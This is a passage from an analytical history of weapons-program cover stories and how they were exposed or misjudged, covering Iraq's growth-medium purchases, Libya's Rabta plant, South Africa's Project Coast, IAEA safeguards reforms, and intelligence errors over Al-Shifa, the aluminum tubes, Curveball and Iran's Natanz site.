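The details of the order did not match hospital use either. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most. The Health Ministry also kept buying medium through its own import division. It ordered a few kilograms each of two types months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tons of the same two types.

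Inspectors found about 22 tons of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. It had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. No one had tried to resupply the looted hospitals, although tons of good medium were still in storage. Iraqi officials first produced delivery documents and then admitted they had "recreated" them.

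The packaging also helped the inspectors trace the supplier, which told them which types it had sold and how much. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, a review in autumn 1994 that compared imports with known uses had already strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

This kind of accounting could show that Iraq had not bought the medium for its hospitals, but not what Iraq had done with it. In its April report, UNSCOM claimed only "a high risk" that Iraq had used some of it to make germs for weapons. The method also depended on Iraq's civilian demand being small and well documented. In a country with a vaccine industry as large as the Soviet Union's, an extra 39 tons might not have stood out.

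### The order of events in 1995

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs for years before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. People often credit his defection with exposing the biological program, but Iraq had admitted to it five weeks earlier. UNSCOM's next report, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), gives the sequence:

| 1995 | What happened |
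|---|---|
| March | Iraq declares that ten people did a little defensive research and nothing more |
| April | UNSCOM reports on the growth medium and Al Hakam |
| 1 July | Iraq admits to an offensive program and to producing germ warfare agents at Al Hakam, but denies putting any into weapons |
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens to stop cooperating unless the UN moves toward lifting sanctions |
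| 4 August | Iraq submits a written declaration that still denies having filled any weapons |
| 7 August | Kamel leaves Baghdad |
| 17 August | Iraq admits that it filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 20 August | Iraqi officials direct UNSCOM to documents on Kamel's farm |

On 20 August UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, publicly complained that Iraq had not given him any documents. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested stopping at a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found boxes holding more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and weapons parts.

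Iraqi officials said Kamel had hidden the programs from the rest of the leadership. This is hard to believe, since they also admitted that a "high authority" had told weapons sites in 1991 to pack up their important papers for the security services.

Ekéus met Kamel only afterward, while traveling home through Jordan. Iraq had therefore made its largest admission before Kamel told UNSCOM anything, presumably because it expected him to talk. Kamel confirmed some points, and according to UNSCOM's record of the interview, he said nuclear blueprints "are still there on microfiches".

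The growth medium was probably the main reason for the July admission, but Iraq also wanted sanctions lifted, and its deputy prime minister had called the biological file the one important issue left. The July account was also dishonest. Iraq knew how much missing medium the inspectors were trying to explain, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that it had adjusted its production figures to match.

UNSCOM had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996, and several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group that the plant's biopesticide work after the Gulf War had also been a cover. Years of false declarations had made Iraq's denials hard to believe, which contributed to American and British officials wrongly concluding in 2002 that it still had biological weapons.

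Most of the papers from the chicken house concerned Iraq's nuclear weapons program, which had little cover beyond its name, Petrochemical Project 3. Iraq had a growing petrochemical industry, so the name would not have caught an outsider's attention, and the program did not have to run a real petrochemical plant to use it.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited only the nuclear facilities that Iraq declared. In September 1991, they uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons project by seizing its records in Baghdad. Iraqi guards then held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days while officials demanded the papers back.

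### Rabta and its German supplier

Libya built its poison gas factory at Rabta, south of Tripoli, and said it was a pharmaceutical plant. The project was called Pharma 150, and its main supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a respectable chemical company in the West German town of Lahr.

In February 1989 the West German government gave parliament a long chronology of what its agencies had known, including material it had kept secret until then (Bundesregierung, 1989). According to the chronology, Imhausen agreed in November 1984 to supply the know-how for a chemical plant to a Hong Kong company called Pen Tsao Materia Medica Center for 32.4 million marks. Pen Tsao had close ties to Imhausen, so Imhausen was more or less selling to itself. Other German suppliers later said they thought they were equipping a drug factory in Hong Kong.

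A third company, Ihsan Barbouti International (IBI), handled the project's money and bought parts. It had an office in Frankfurt.

The government received a good tip early on. On 5 July 1985 its embassy in Moscow reported that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a drug plant whose location was secret. The secrecy and some odd requests about the piping had made experts on the project suspicious, and someone had mentioned Libya as the real destination. The foreign intelligence service, the BND, answered that it had no information, that many German companies could build such a plant and that the piping proved nothing.

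The export office checked its files and found that Imhausen had not applied for a license to export anything, even to Hong Kong. The company next appears in the chronology in May 1988.

The BND found Rabta much sooner than it found the supplier. In August 1987 it concluded from a satellite photograph that the new site was very probably a chemical weapons plant. In January 1988 it reported that no West German company seemed to be involved. In May the Americans named Imhausen in a diplomatic note. German officials asked for more details but received none.

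Customs investigators then worked on the case in secret for months without finding a crime, partly because German law had a gap. A company needed a license to export equipment for a chemical plant of this kind, but not to export the plans, and a German engineer could legally help build a poison gas factory abroad. In the first days of January 1989, auditors went through Imhausen's books and found no sign of illegal exports to Libya.

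By then the American accusations were public. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his foreign minister at first rejected them, although the CIA director had briefed both men in November. McCartney reported in the *Washington Post* (*W. Germany Sets New Control Measures*) that on 11 January the government acknowledged "indications" that two companies had made unauthorized exports.

American analysts had based their case on what the plant looked like. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task* reports two of their arguments, that drug factories are usually much smaller than chemical weapons plants and that weapons plants tend to lack the drums and packaging needed to ship a product. Both are fair reasons for suspicion, but they are generalizations, and Libya could answer that its factory was big and unfinished.

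IBI's own papers were better evidence. In December 1988 an informant began giving German investigators boxes of them, some padded out with shoes and office rubbish. In January BND analysts studied the drawings among them and found that the drug plant had airtight doors and other safety features that drug makers do not need, and that it was unusually large for a factory with only two products. The spaces for company names on the drawings were blank.

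The papers also covered a metalworking plant. Its drawings showed production lines for hollow casings, probably for shells and bombs. A company making very potent medicine might want airtight doors, but it would have no use for bomb casings.

In its February report, the government accepted that Libya had intended Rabta for chemical weapons from the beginning. Prosecutors in Mannheim reached the same conclusion in March 1990, after seizing about 3,000 files and questioning more than 200 witnesses. They described the plant as "solely intended" for making poison gas (Los Angeles Times, *Aim of Libya Plant Was Poison Gas*, 1990).

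It is less clear how much gas the plant had made by early 1989. According to an article reproduced on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon document site, a pilot plant made small amounts of mustard gas in early 1988 before a leak stopped production. In January 1989, the BND thought the factory had done only test runs.

Libya did not change its account of the plant at Rabta. A senior official promised in December 1988 that anyone interested could visit in a few months, but when the German ambassador asked Muammar Gaddafi to allow an international inspection, Libya replied that it would accept only inspections that applied to every country. A fire at Rabta in March 1990 was first reported to have wrecked the plant, but the damage was limited and the fire was very probably a hoax.

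Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2003. The next year it asked permission to convert Rabta into a real drug factory, and an American cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* describes diplomats gathering support for the request.

### Project Coast

South Africa's front companies did the research themselves. The military's chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, had two main ones. Delta G Scientific, in Midrand, did the chemical work, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, led the program.

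Both companies also did ordinary commercial work, and Delta G did enough of it that Sentrachem, a large South African chemical company, bought the firm in 1993. Nothing about Roodeplaat's offices looked military. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why Project Coast still matters* describes face-brick walls, wood paneling, carpet tiles and a brown-and-beige color scheme.

Bale reports in *South Africa's Project Coast* that the military paid the companies through "private" bank accounts it had opened for the purpose. Another front, Infladel, managed the finances of both laboratories. Bale considers the most characteristic part of the program to be the hard-to-trace poisons it developed for assassinating opponents of the government. Assassination requires only small quantities of poison, so such a program would not have left inspectors anything like 39 tons of growth medium to count.

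According to the final report of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, the surgeon general was officially in charge of the program. A committee that included the chiefs of staff of the defense force and of military intelligence approved its budget. But the commission called the surgeon general's control "nominal" and found "numerous bizarre aberrations of policy, management and intent". Bale thinks there may have been a second, unofficial chain of command.

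In the early 1990s, as apartheid was ending, the government privatized the companies. The Mail & Guardian reported that prominent people in Project Coast acquired state assets worth more than 50 million rand for investments of as little as 350,000 rand. The deals drew the attention of the Office for Serious Economic Offences, which investigated fraud. The office could ask who had owned the laboratories and what the buyers had paid, which gave it a way into the program that a weapons inspector would have lacked.

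In January 1997 police arrested Basson on drug charges and then recovered trunks full of Project Coast documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on the program in 1998. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb took part in the commission's investigation. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), their history of the program, also draws on interviews and on evidence from Basson's criminal trial, which ended in 2002 with his acquittal on all charges. The defense force maintained that the program had been purely defensive.

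### How the three covers compare

Inspectors used import records to disprove Iraq's cover stories, and Kamel's defection then revealed much of what Iraq was still hiding. The inspectors could demand those records only because Iraq had lost a war. Nobody had such rights in Libya, but its supplier was in a country with prosecutors and a free press. Political change was decisive in South Africa, where the new government had much less reason to protect the program and the commission could call its scientists to testify.

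Every broker and bank account that Iraq used to hide its purchases also raised their price. Iraq expected export controls to get tighter, so it bought some goods in far larger quantities than it needed at the time. That may be why it bought the 39 tons of growth medium that became the inspectors' best clue, though UNMOVIC does not say so.

Libya paid its supplier to keep quiet. Time's *West Germany* puts the contract at $150 million and the profit of Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, at $12 million. The contract figure is far higher than the 32.4 million marks that German auditors found, probably because it covered more than the know-how. South Africa lost the most at the end, when program insiders bought the companies cheaply.

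Iraq could keep its biological program to a small circle because the program began with a staff of ten. Project Coast employed more people. According to Crime Library, a website that summarizes Gould and Folb's research, not all the scientists and medical staff at its front companies knew what their work was for.

Several people at Imhausen knew what the contract was for. Accounts differ on what Hippenstiel-Imhausen admitted at his trial in 1990. According to Time, he said he had realized soon after taking the contract that it was for nerve gas. JTA's *West German Gets Five-year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant* says he confessed to illegal sales but would not say whether he had known their purpose. He was sentenced to five years for export violations and tax fraud.

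A year later the same court convicted three of his colleagues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. One of them, chief chemist Eugen Lang, received a 16-month sentence. JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* describes him producing a check for 225,000 marks in the courtroom. He told the judges that it was his bonus from the Rabta project and that he was giving it away.

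## Mismatches as warning signs, and the false alarms of 1998 to 2003

As late as November 1990, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq's work had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization," according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an official American inquiry's 2005 report.

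The IAEA responded by developing ways to look for undeclared nuclear sites. The intelligence agencies resolved not to be fooled again, and in 2002 they reported Iraqi weapons programs that did not exist.

### How the IAEA learned to look for undeclared work

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that a government still had the nuclear material it had declared. A government that processed undeclared uranium in an undeclared plant could pass every check. Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, close to buildings inspectors regularly visited.

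The agency worked out its reforms in Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was supposed to take two years. The IAEA says it already had the legal authority for some of them, such as using satellite pictures, asking for building designs earlier, and environmental sampling. Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces and analyzing the particles to learn what nuclear material people handled there.

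Under the old rule, a government could withhold a plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the building was nearly finished. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors can then walk through the site during construction and ask about any shielded room or run of pipe that isn't in the drawings. The American scientists who visited Dimona in 1964 had only a sketch map that one of them drew during the visit.

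IAEA staff and outside experts wrote the Physical Model in the late 1990s so that the agency would know what to look for. It describes the known routes from uranium ore to bomb material and lists the indicators of each step, such as special equipment, dual-use equipment, materials, training and waste. It rates an indicator as strong if it rarely appears without the nuclear activity, as with a finished centrifuge rotor, and as weak if it has many other possible causes, as with a good vacuum pump. Analysts can use the model to work out which routes a particular country could take and what they would expect to see along each.

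The remaining reforms needed new legal authority, which the IAEA's board provided in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. An IAEA booklet says the protocol mainly aims to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". A government that accepts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the government also reports its trade in equipment for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, and its general nuclear plans for the next ten years. The IAEA can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports and ask for access to a site to resolve a discrepancy.

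The protocol limits where inspectors can go, and governments can decline to sign it. By May 2023, 135 of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified one, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

### Which mismatches innocent plants also show

The earlier cases include six broad kinds of mismatch, and every one of them can have an innocent cause.

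| Kind of mismatch | Example from a weapons program | Where it also occurs innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Size and power supply | Dimona's reactor was at least ten times as large as Israel claimed | Plants built for expected growth, and heavy users of electricity such as aluminum smelters |
| Containment | Airtight doors at Rabta | Vaccine plants, disease laboratories and makers of very potent drugs |
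| Security | An electric fence and motion sensors at Stepnogorsk | Chemical plants and companies with trade secrets |
| Staff | Army germ specialists at a Soviet pesticide plant | Companies that hire former soldiers or weapons scientists |
| Purchases | 39 tons of growth medium for Iraqi hospitals that used less than 200 kilograms a year | Buyers who order by mistake or stock up before a shortage |
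| Missing products | No drums or packaging at Rabta for shipping medicine | New, unfinished or bankrupt factories |

Security is usually the weakest of these signs, and containment is only slightly stronger at plants that handle germs or poisons. The usefulness of power supply as a sign depends on the technology. Electromagnetic separation, one of the ways Iraq tried to enrich uranium before 1991, consumes enormous amounts of electricity, but a small centrifuge plant can run on about as much as an ordinary factory uses.

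Purchases are often the best evidence available to an outsider, because someone can calculate what the civilian customer needs and compare it with what was bought. A steel chamber for testing munitions, like the one at Stepnogorsk, is stronger evidence, but an outsider usually has to get into the building to see it, and by then outsiders already suspect a weapons program.

### How much one sign is worth

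Analysts can measure the strength of a sign by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of weapons sites that show the sign ÷ share of civilian sites that show it

To use the ratio, they convert the starting probability into odds, multiply the odds by the ratio, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose that 1 in 200 plants of some type hides weapons work, and that a certain sign appears at 80 percent of weapons sites and 5 percent of civilian ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has a full list of hidden programs to measure them from, and the known programs are the ones somebody exposed.

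| Independent signs seen | Odds of weapons work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet checked | 1 to 199 | 0.5 percent |
| One | 16 to 199 | 7 percent |
| Two | 256 to 199 | 56 percent |
| Three | 4,096 to 199 | 95 percent |

Only about 7 percent of plants with the sign would be hiding weapons work, even though the sign is sixteen times as common at weapons sites, because weapons sites are rare. Out of 2,000 plants, 10 would be hiding weapons work, and 8 of those would show the sign. So would about 100 of the 1,990 civilian plants. If a government bombed every plant with the sign, more than nine in ten of the plants it hit would be civilian.

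Missing signs are evidence too. In this example, 20 percent of weapons sites lack the sign, compared with 95 percent of civilian ones, so its absence divides the odds that a plant is hiding weapons work by almost five. A plant that shows one sign and lacks another has less than a 2 percent chance of doing so.

The multiplication works only if the signs are independent, meaning that among civilian plants, and among weapons sites, those with one sign are no more likely to have the next. Real signs often occur together. A civilian plant that handles dangerous chemicals, for example, may have both air filters and armed guards because of the chemicals. Suppose that guards are present at half of the civilian plants with filters and at 90 percent of the weapons sites with filters. Seeing the guards then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the two signs together give a 13 percent probability of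 a weapons site, instead of 56 percent.

The error can be larger when every sign comes from one informant, because a liar can invent three signs as easily as one. Suppose someone tells such a false story about one innocent plant in fifty. The story can then multiply the odds by at most 50, however many signs it contains. The probability stays at or below about 20 percent, although an analyst who treated the three signs as independent would have calculated 95 percent.

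### The Al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people. American officials also had reports that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, wanted chemical weapons.

Their main physical evidence against the factory was soil that a CIA operative had secretly collected near it. A laboratory had found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical that forms late in the process of making the nerve agent VX.

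Most of the other evidence suggested an ordinary factory. The American government said the target was inside a "secured chemical plant", in a statement quoted by the Acronym Institute. But Hirst (1998), in *The "Secret" Chemical Factory That No One Tried To Hide*, reported that road signs led visitors to the plant and that a sweets and sesame factory stood beside it. The security firm Kroll Associates found no more security than any chemical plant would have, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which presents Kroll's findings as part of the case for the factory's owner, Salah Idris.

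The factory also had real products. CBS News' *Sudan Plant* described thousands of medicine bottles and pill packages in the ruins. On the day of the attack, Germany's ambassador told his ministry that the factory mainly made medicines such as antibiotics and malaria drugs, according to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. This was a reason for doubt, though it did not rule out secret work, since Biopreparat's factories also made real medicines and pesticides. Two former members of the National Security Council staff, defending the attack in The New York Review of Books, admit that the CIA knew the factory made medicines but that the cabinet officials who recommended the strike never got this information.

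The CIA concluded that EMPTA, the chemical found in the soil sample, had no commercial use anywhere in the world, and that only VX production could explain the amount found. If so, the sample was a much stronger sign of weapons work than any fence. But the government had relied on one operative and one laboratory, and it would not let independent chemists check the result.

In September 1998 Idris commissioned his own tests, which Rouhi (1999) described in a chemistry magazine article, *Analytical credibility*. European laboratories searched samples from the ruins for EMPTA and its breakdown product, EMPA, and found neither. Chemists also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 percent of it after five days. But EMPA should last much longer, probably for years. British scientists had found a very similar compound, left by the nerve agent sarin, in a Kurdish village four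 years after a chemical attack.

Idris paid for this work, and his samples came from different ground than the CIA's. The journalist Roy Gutman, in a passage reproduced on the website 911plus, writes that the CIA's operative took the soil from across the road. So the tests do not show that the CIA's laboratory was wrong. But a factory that made EMPTA would probably have left some EMPA on its own grounds.

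The timing of the American sample is also odd. The operative supposedly collected it two months before the attack, and the laboratory analyzed it a month later. If EMPTA disappears from Sudanese soil within days, the operative must have arrived soon after a spill and then stored the soil in a way that preserved the chemical. This could have happened, but having to assume it makes the result harder to accept without a second test. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that even a correct result showed only that EMPTA had been there months before the attack.

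American officials also said they believed the factory belonged to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, to which bin Laden had given money. According to a declassified paper from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), the intelligence agencies had inferred this tie partly from the soil sample, along with the corporation's association with chemical weapons and its links to bin Laden. Without the sample there was much less reason to believe in the tie, so the tie could not confirm the sample. In the worked example, someone who counted both as separate evidence would think the probability was 56 percent when it was much closer to 7.

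The agencies had other reports about bin Laden and the factory. One of his money managers, who had defected to Saudi Arabia, claimed that bin Laden had invested in it, and another source alleged that he owned it. As the paper summarizes them, neither claim was about what the factory made.

The former White House officials rely heavily on Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector who testified in 2001. Al-Fadl visited a building in another part of Khartoum in 1993 or early 1994, where people told him chemical weapons work was going on. The officials conclude that both sites were probably involved. But if al-Fadl was right, his testimony is mainly evidence against the other building. The officials concede that the United States may have hit the wrong target.

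No court has settled the matter. When the company sued, American judges held that the government was immune whether its judgment was "inaccurate or not", according to the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*. Someone may have stored or spilled EMPTA nearby. But the American government told reporters that it knew "with high confidence" that the factory produced the chemical, and nothing it has released justifies that confidence.

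### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies agreed in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear program.

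Iraq said it wanted the tubes for rockets, and it was almost certainly telling the truth. The WMD Commission found that they were made of the same alloy as the tubes in Iraq's 81-millimeter Nasser 81 rocket and had exactly the same dimensions. Iraq had declared that use to the IAEA in 1996. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had also made rockets from the alloy.

The CIA had three main reasons for thinking that ordinary rockets could not explain Iraq's purchase of the tubes: the alloy, the price and the tight manufacturing tolerances. The alloy was a common choice. The price was also normal, since Iraq paid up to $17.50 a tube and an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for one with looser tolerances. The tolerances did look excessive for a rocket, but they were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges.

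The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. The Department of Energy's specialists thought they were too narrow and their walls too thick. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more centrifuges than any country seeking a first bomb had ever run. An order that large makes more sense for rockets, because an army uses them up.

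Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took this as evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges. But the strength of that evidence also depended on how likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it wanted them only for rockets. That was very likely, since Iraq had used identical tubes in its rockets before.

The CIA had a chance to check whether Iraq's tubes were for rockets. Iraq had copied its Nasser 81 rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It was also reassured by the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were wrong for rockets, but the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions.

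The Army's experts dismissed Iraq's explanation as "a poorly disguised cover story". Iraq would have said "rockets" whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so its statement should have barely changed analysts' estimates of which it was building. By treating the denial as a sign of guilt, analysts made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found an ordinary explanation for the tolerances. The head of Iraq's military industry demanded quick results, so his engineers did not have time to study why their rockets scattered. Some tightened the specifications hoping this would help, and others did it to look effective. The group also found that Iraq had accepted worse tubes from its own factories for the same rockets, and attributed this to bureaucracy and fear. An outsider could easily have mistaken these oddities in a genuine rocket program for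 signs of a cover.

The Department of Energy judged the tubes correctly but still endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It cited other purchases, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, all of which the commission considered weak evidence. The commission found no political pressure on analysts, but one of the department's analysts told it that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the other agencies.

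### Curveball and the trailers

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He said Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants, which it could have moved to avoid inspectors. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost a hundred reports based on what he said.

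The October 2002 estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. It cited several sources for its claim about mobile plants, but besides Curveball there were only three, each with a single report. One later took back his story. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

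In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile plants to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, it too relied mainly on Curveball. CIA officers had expressed serious doubts about him in the preceding weeks, but nobody told Powell.

After the invasion, American-led forces found two trailers that seemed to match Curveball's description, and in May 2003 the CIA said they were probably germ plants. Curveball recognized components in photographs of the trailers. Like the military tie at Al-Shifa, this was not independent evidence, because his own description had made the trailers suspicious. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers' builders had almost certainly designed them only to produce hydrogen.

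Britain made similar mistakes. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that Britain had few primary human sources in Iraq and that postwar checks cast doubt on "a high proportion" of them, according to excerpts in Fox News' *Raw Data*. Butler criticized officials for placing more weight on some human reports "than they could reasonably bear", as quoted in an article on the CIA's website. Britain also had to withdraw claims that Iraq had recently made biological agents, according to the Acronym Institute's summary of the review.

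### How to judge an insider

Curveball's claims were accepted partly because Defense HUMINT and the analysts each left the checking to the other. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and considered a source valid if analysts found the information credible. The analysts found Curveball's information credible because it was detailed and made technical sense. The commission objected that analysts can judge only whether a story is consistent, plausible and suited to the access the source claims. The people who handle a source also have to find out whether that access was real, what the source wants and whether someone hostile controls the source.

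A source's access is often the easiest thing to check, because records and former colleagues can show where he worked. Pasechnik, the Biopreparat defector, had run one of the institutes he described. Al-Fadl had been inside the building in Khartoum but knew about the weapons only secondhand, and he could not explain what chemical weapons did. Curveball claimed to have seen an accident at a mobile plant kill 12 workers in 1998. His former supervisors said his employer had fired him in 1995, and travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998. None of the people he named as designers of the plants knew who he was.

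Some of the British reports came from a trusted source who was quoting someone new. That source's good record could not show whether the new person had seen anything.

Motive is a poorer guide, since people who tell the truth may also want money or a visa. Al-Fadl had stolen from bin Laden and was cooperating under a plea agreement, but his account of how al-Qaeda worked was valuable. In Curveball's case, timing was a better clue than motive. A CIA officer noticed that his stories had improved while he needed help with resettlement, and that he became less forthcoming once he no longer needed it.

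The detail in Curveball's account impressed the analysts most. American contractors built a version of the plant from his description, and it worked. But a chemical engineer could be expected to describe a workable plant, so this did not show that Iraq had built any. Detail is more useful when the source could not easily have invented it and someone else can check it. Vanunu's photographs of the plant under Dimona met both conditions.

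Independent confirmation has to concern the point in dispute. The CIA had confirmed that some buildings were where Curveball said they were. The officer who doubted him argued that this showed only that he had been there, and that he could have read some of the other details in public sources.

Documents can fail this test too. Three intelligence reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger all depended on forged papers. The IAEA spotted the forgery as soon as it received copies. Among other mistakes, one letter referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had not yet checked whether the papers were authentic when President George W. Bush mentioned Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union address.

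Evidence against Curveball had been available since 2001. He had identified a site where he said trailers carried the mobile plants along a particular route. Two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across that route. American analysts dismissed this, guessing that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In March 2004, a year after the invasion, CIA officers finally asked Curveball about the wall in person. He couldn't explain it, and the agency withdrew his reports.

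## Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop and the exposure of Natanz

Iran was building a centrifuge plant near Natanz, in the center of the country, while American analysts were arguing over whether Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges. Iran had developed its centrifuges at the Tehran workshop of a company called Kalaye Electric. During 2003 it admitted in stages what it had done there, usually after IAEA inspectors had found something that did not fit its previous account.

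A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. A cascade can enrich uranium for power-station fuel (typically 3 to 5 percent uranium-235) or for bombs (generally over 90 percent).

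### The workshop in Tehran

Kalaye Electric occupied a walled compound on the Ab-Ali highway, with two large workshops and some smaller buildings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005) translates the name as "electric goods" and suggests that Iran chose it as a disguise. The company next door, Chemi Daroo, had its name on its roof, so the institute could confirm from a satellite image that it had the right compound. Centrifuge research on this scale needs no reactor dome or unusual supply of electricity, so little about Kalaye itself stood out in satellite images.

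Iran has said it concentrated its centrifuge work at Kalaye from 1997 to 2002. By the end of that period, its engineers had fed uranium gas into a small cascade of 19 machines. They then moved the research to Natanz, and Kalaye went on making components.

There is little evidence that Iran called Kalaye a watch factory, although this is the best-known detail about the site. The claim first came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, whose representative said at a press conference in February 2003 that the site "has been registered as a watch making factory" (Baragona 2003, *Iran / Nuclear*, Voice of America). Two years later, the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that Iran had told the IAEA that Kalaye was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge components. The IAEA's reports from June and August 2003 do not mention watches.

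If Iran did use this cover story with the inspectors, it gave most of it up as soon as they asked. In February 2003 Iranian officials acknowledged that Kalaye had made centrifuge parts, but they said that nobody had ever tested a centrifuge with nuclear material, there or anywhere else in Iran. This denial was much more useful to Iran than the cover story, because under its safeguards agreement a workshop that only made centrifuge parts was not a nuclear facility. Iran did not have to declare the workshop unless someone put uranium into the machines.

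### The announcement of August 2002

Alireza Jafarzadeh, the opposition group's American representative, had made Natanz public on 14 August 2002. He said in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002) that Iran had two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. MERIP's *The US and the Iranian Nuclear Impasse* (2006) describes the group as the "political wing" of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, which wanted to overthrow Iran's government.

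Jafarzadeh said that Iran was building Natanz under the cover of a project to control the spread of the desert. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had apparently told the governor's office in nearby Kashan nothing about the project, which led to a row, and guards had turned away a deputy governor-general of the province who came to see it. Officials would normally be welcome at a desert-control project, so anyone who heard about this would have had reason to wonder what was being built.

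He also named the front companies. "Kala Electric" handled the work for Natanz from an office in Tehran, and its director also ran the Natanz project. The Mesbah Energy Company was the front for Arak, where Iran was building a heavy water plant. The atomic energy organization's personnel office supposedly had no record of the Arak project, and the state planning body did not supervise its budget.

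Much of this was correct. Both sites existed, and Kalaye Electric did belong to the centrifuge program. But the group was vague or wrong about Natanz's purpose. Jafarzadeh's published remarks call it only a nuclear facility, while Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group had described "a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab". This was not completely wrong, since enriching uranium is one step in producing fuel, but others understood it to mean a plant that makes finished uranium into reactor fuel.

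*Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) corrected the mistake that December. Albright and Hinderstein had used the group's information to find both sites and bought satellite images of them. They judged from the buildings at Natanz that the site was most likely a centrifuge plant and unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant.

Some of the group's other claims were far worse. In *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (2003), the National Council of Resistance of Iran alleged that Iran had bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s but had been unable to bring them home. The group also said Iran was trying to have a nuclear arsenal by 2004 or 2005. In August 2005 the group announced that Iran was "95 percent" of the way to a bomb, according to UPI's *Iran Two Years From Atom Bomb* (2005).

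### Who already knew

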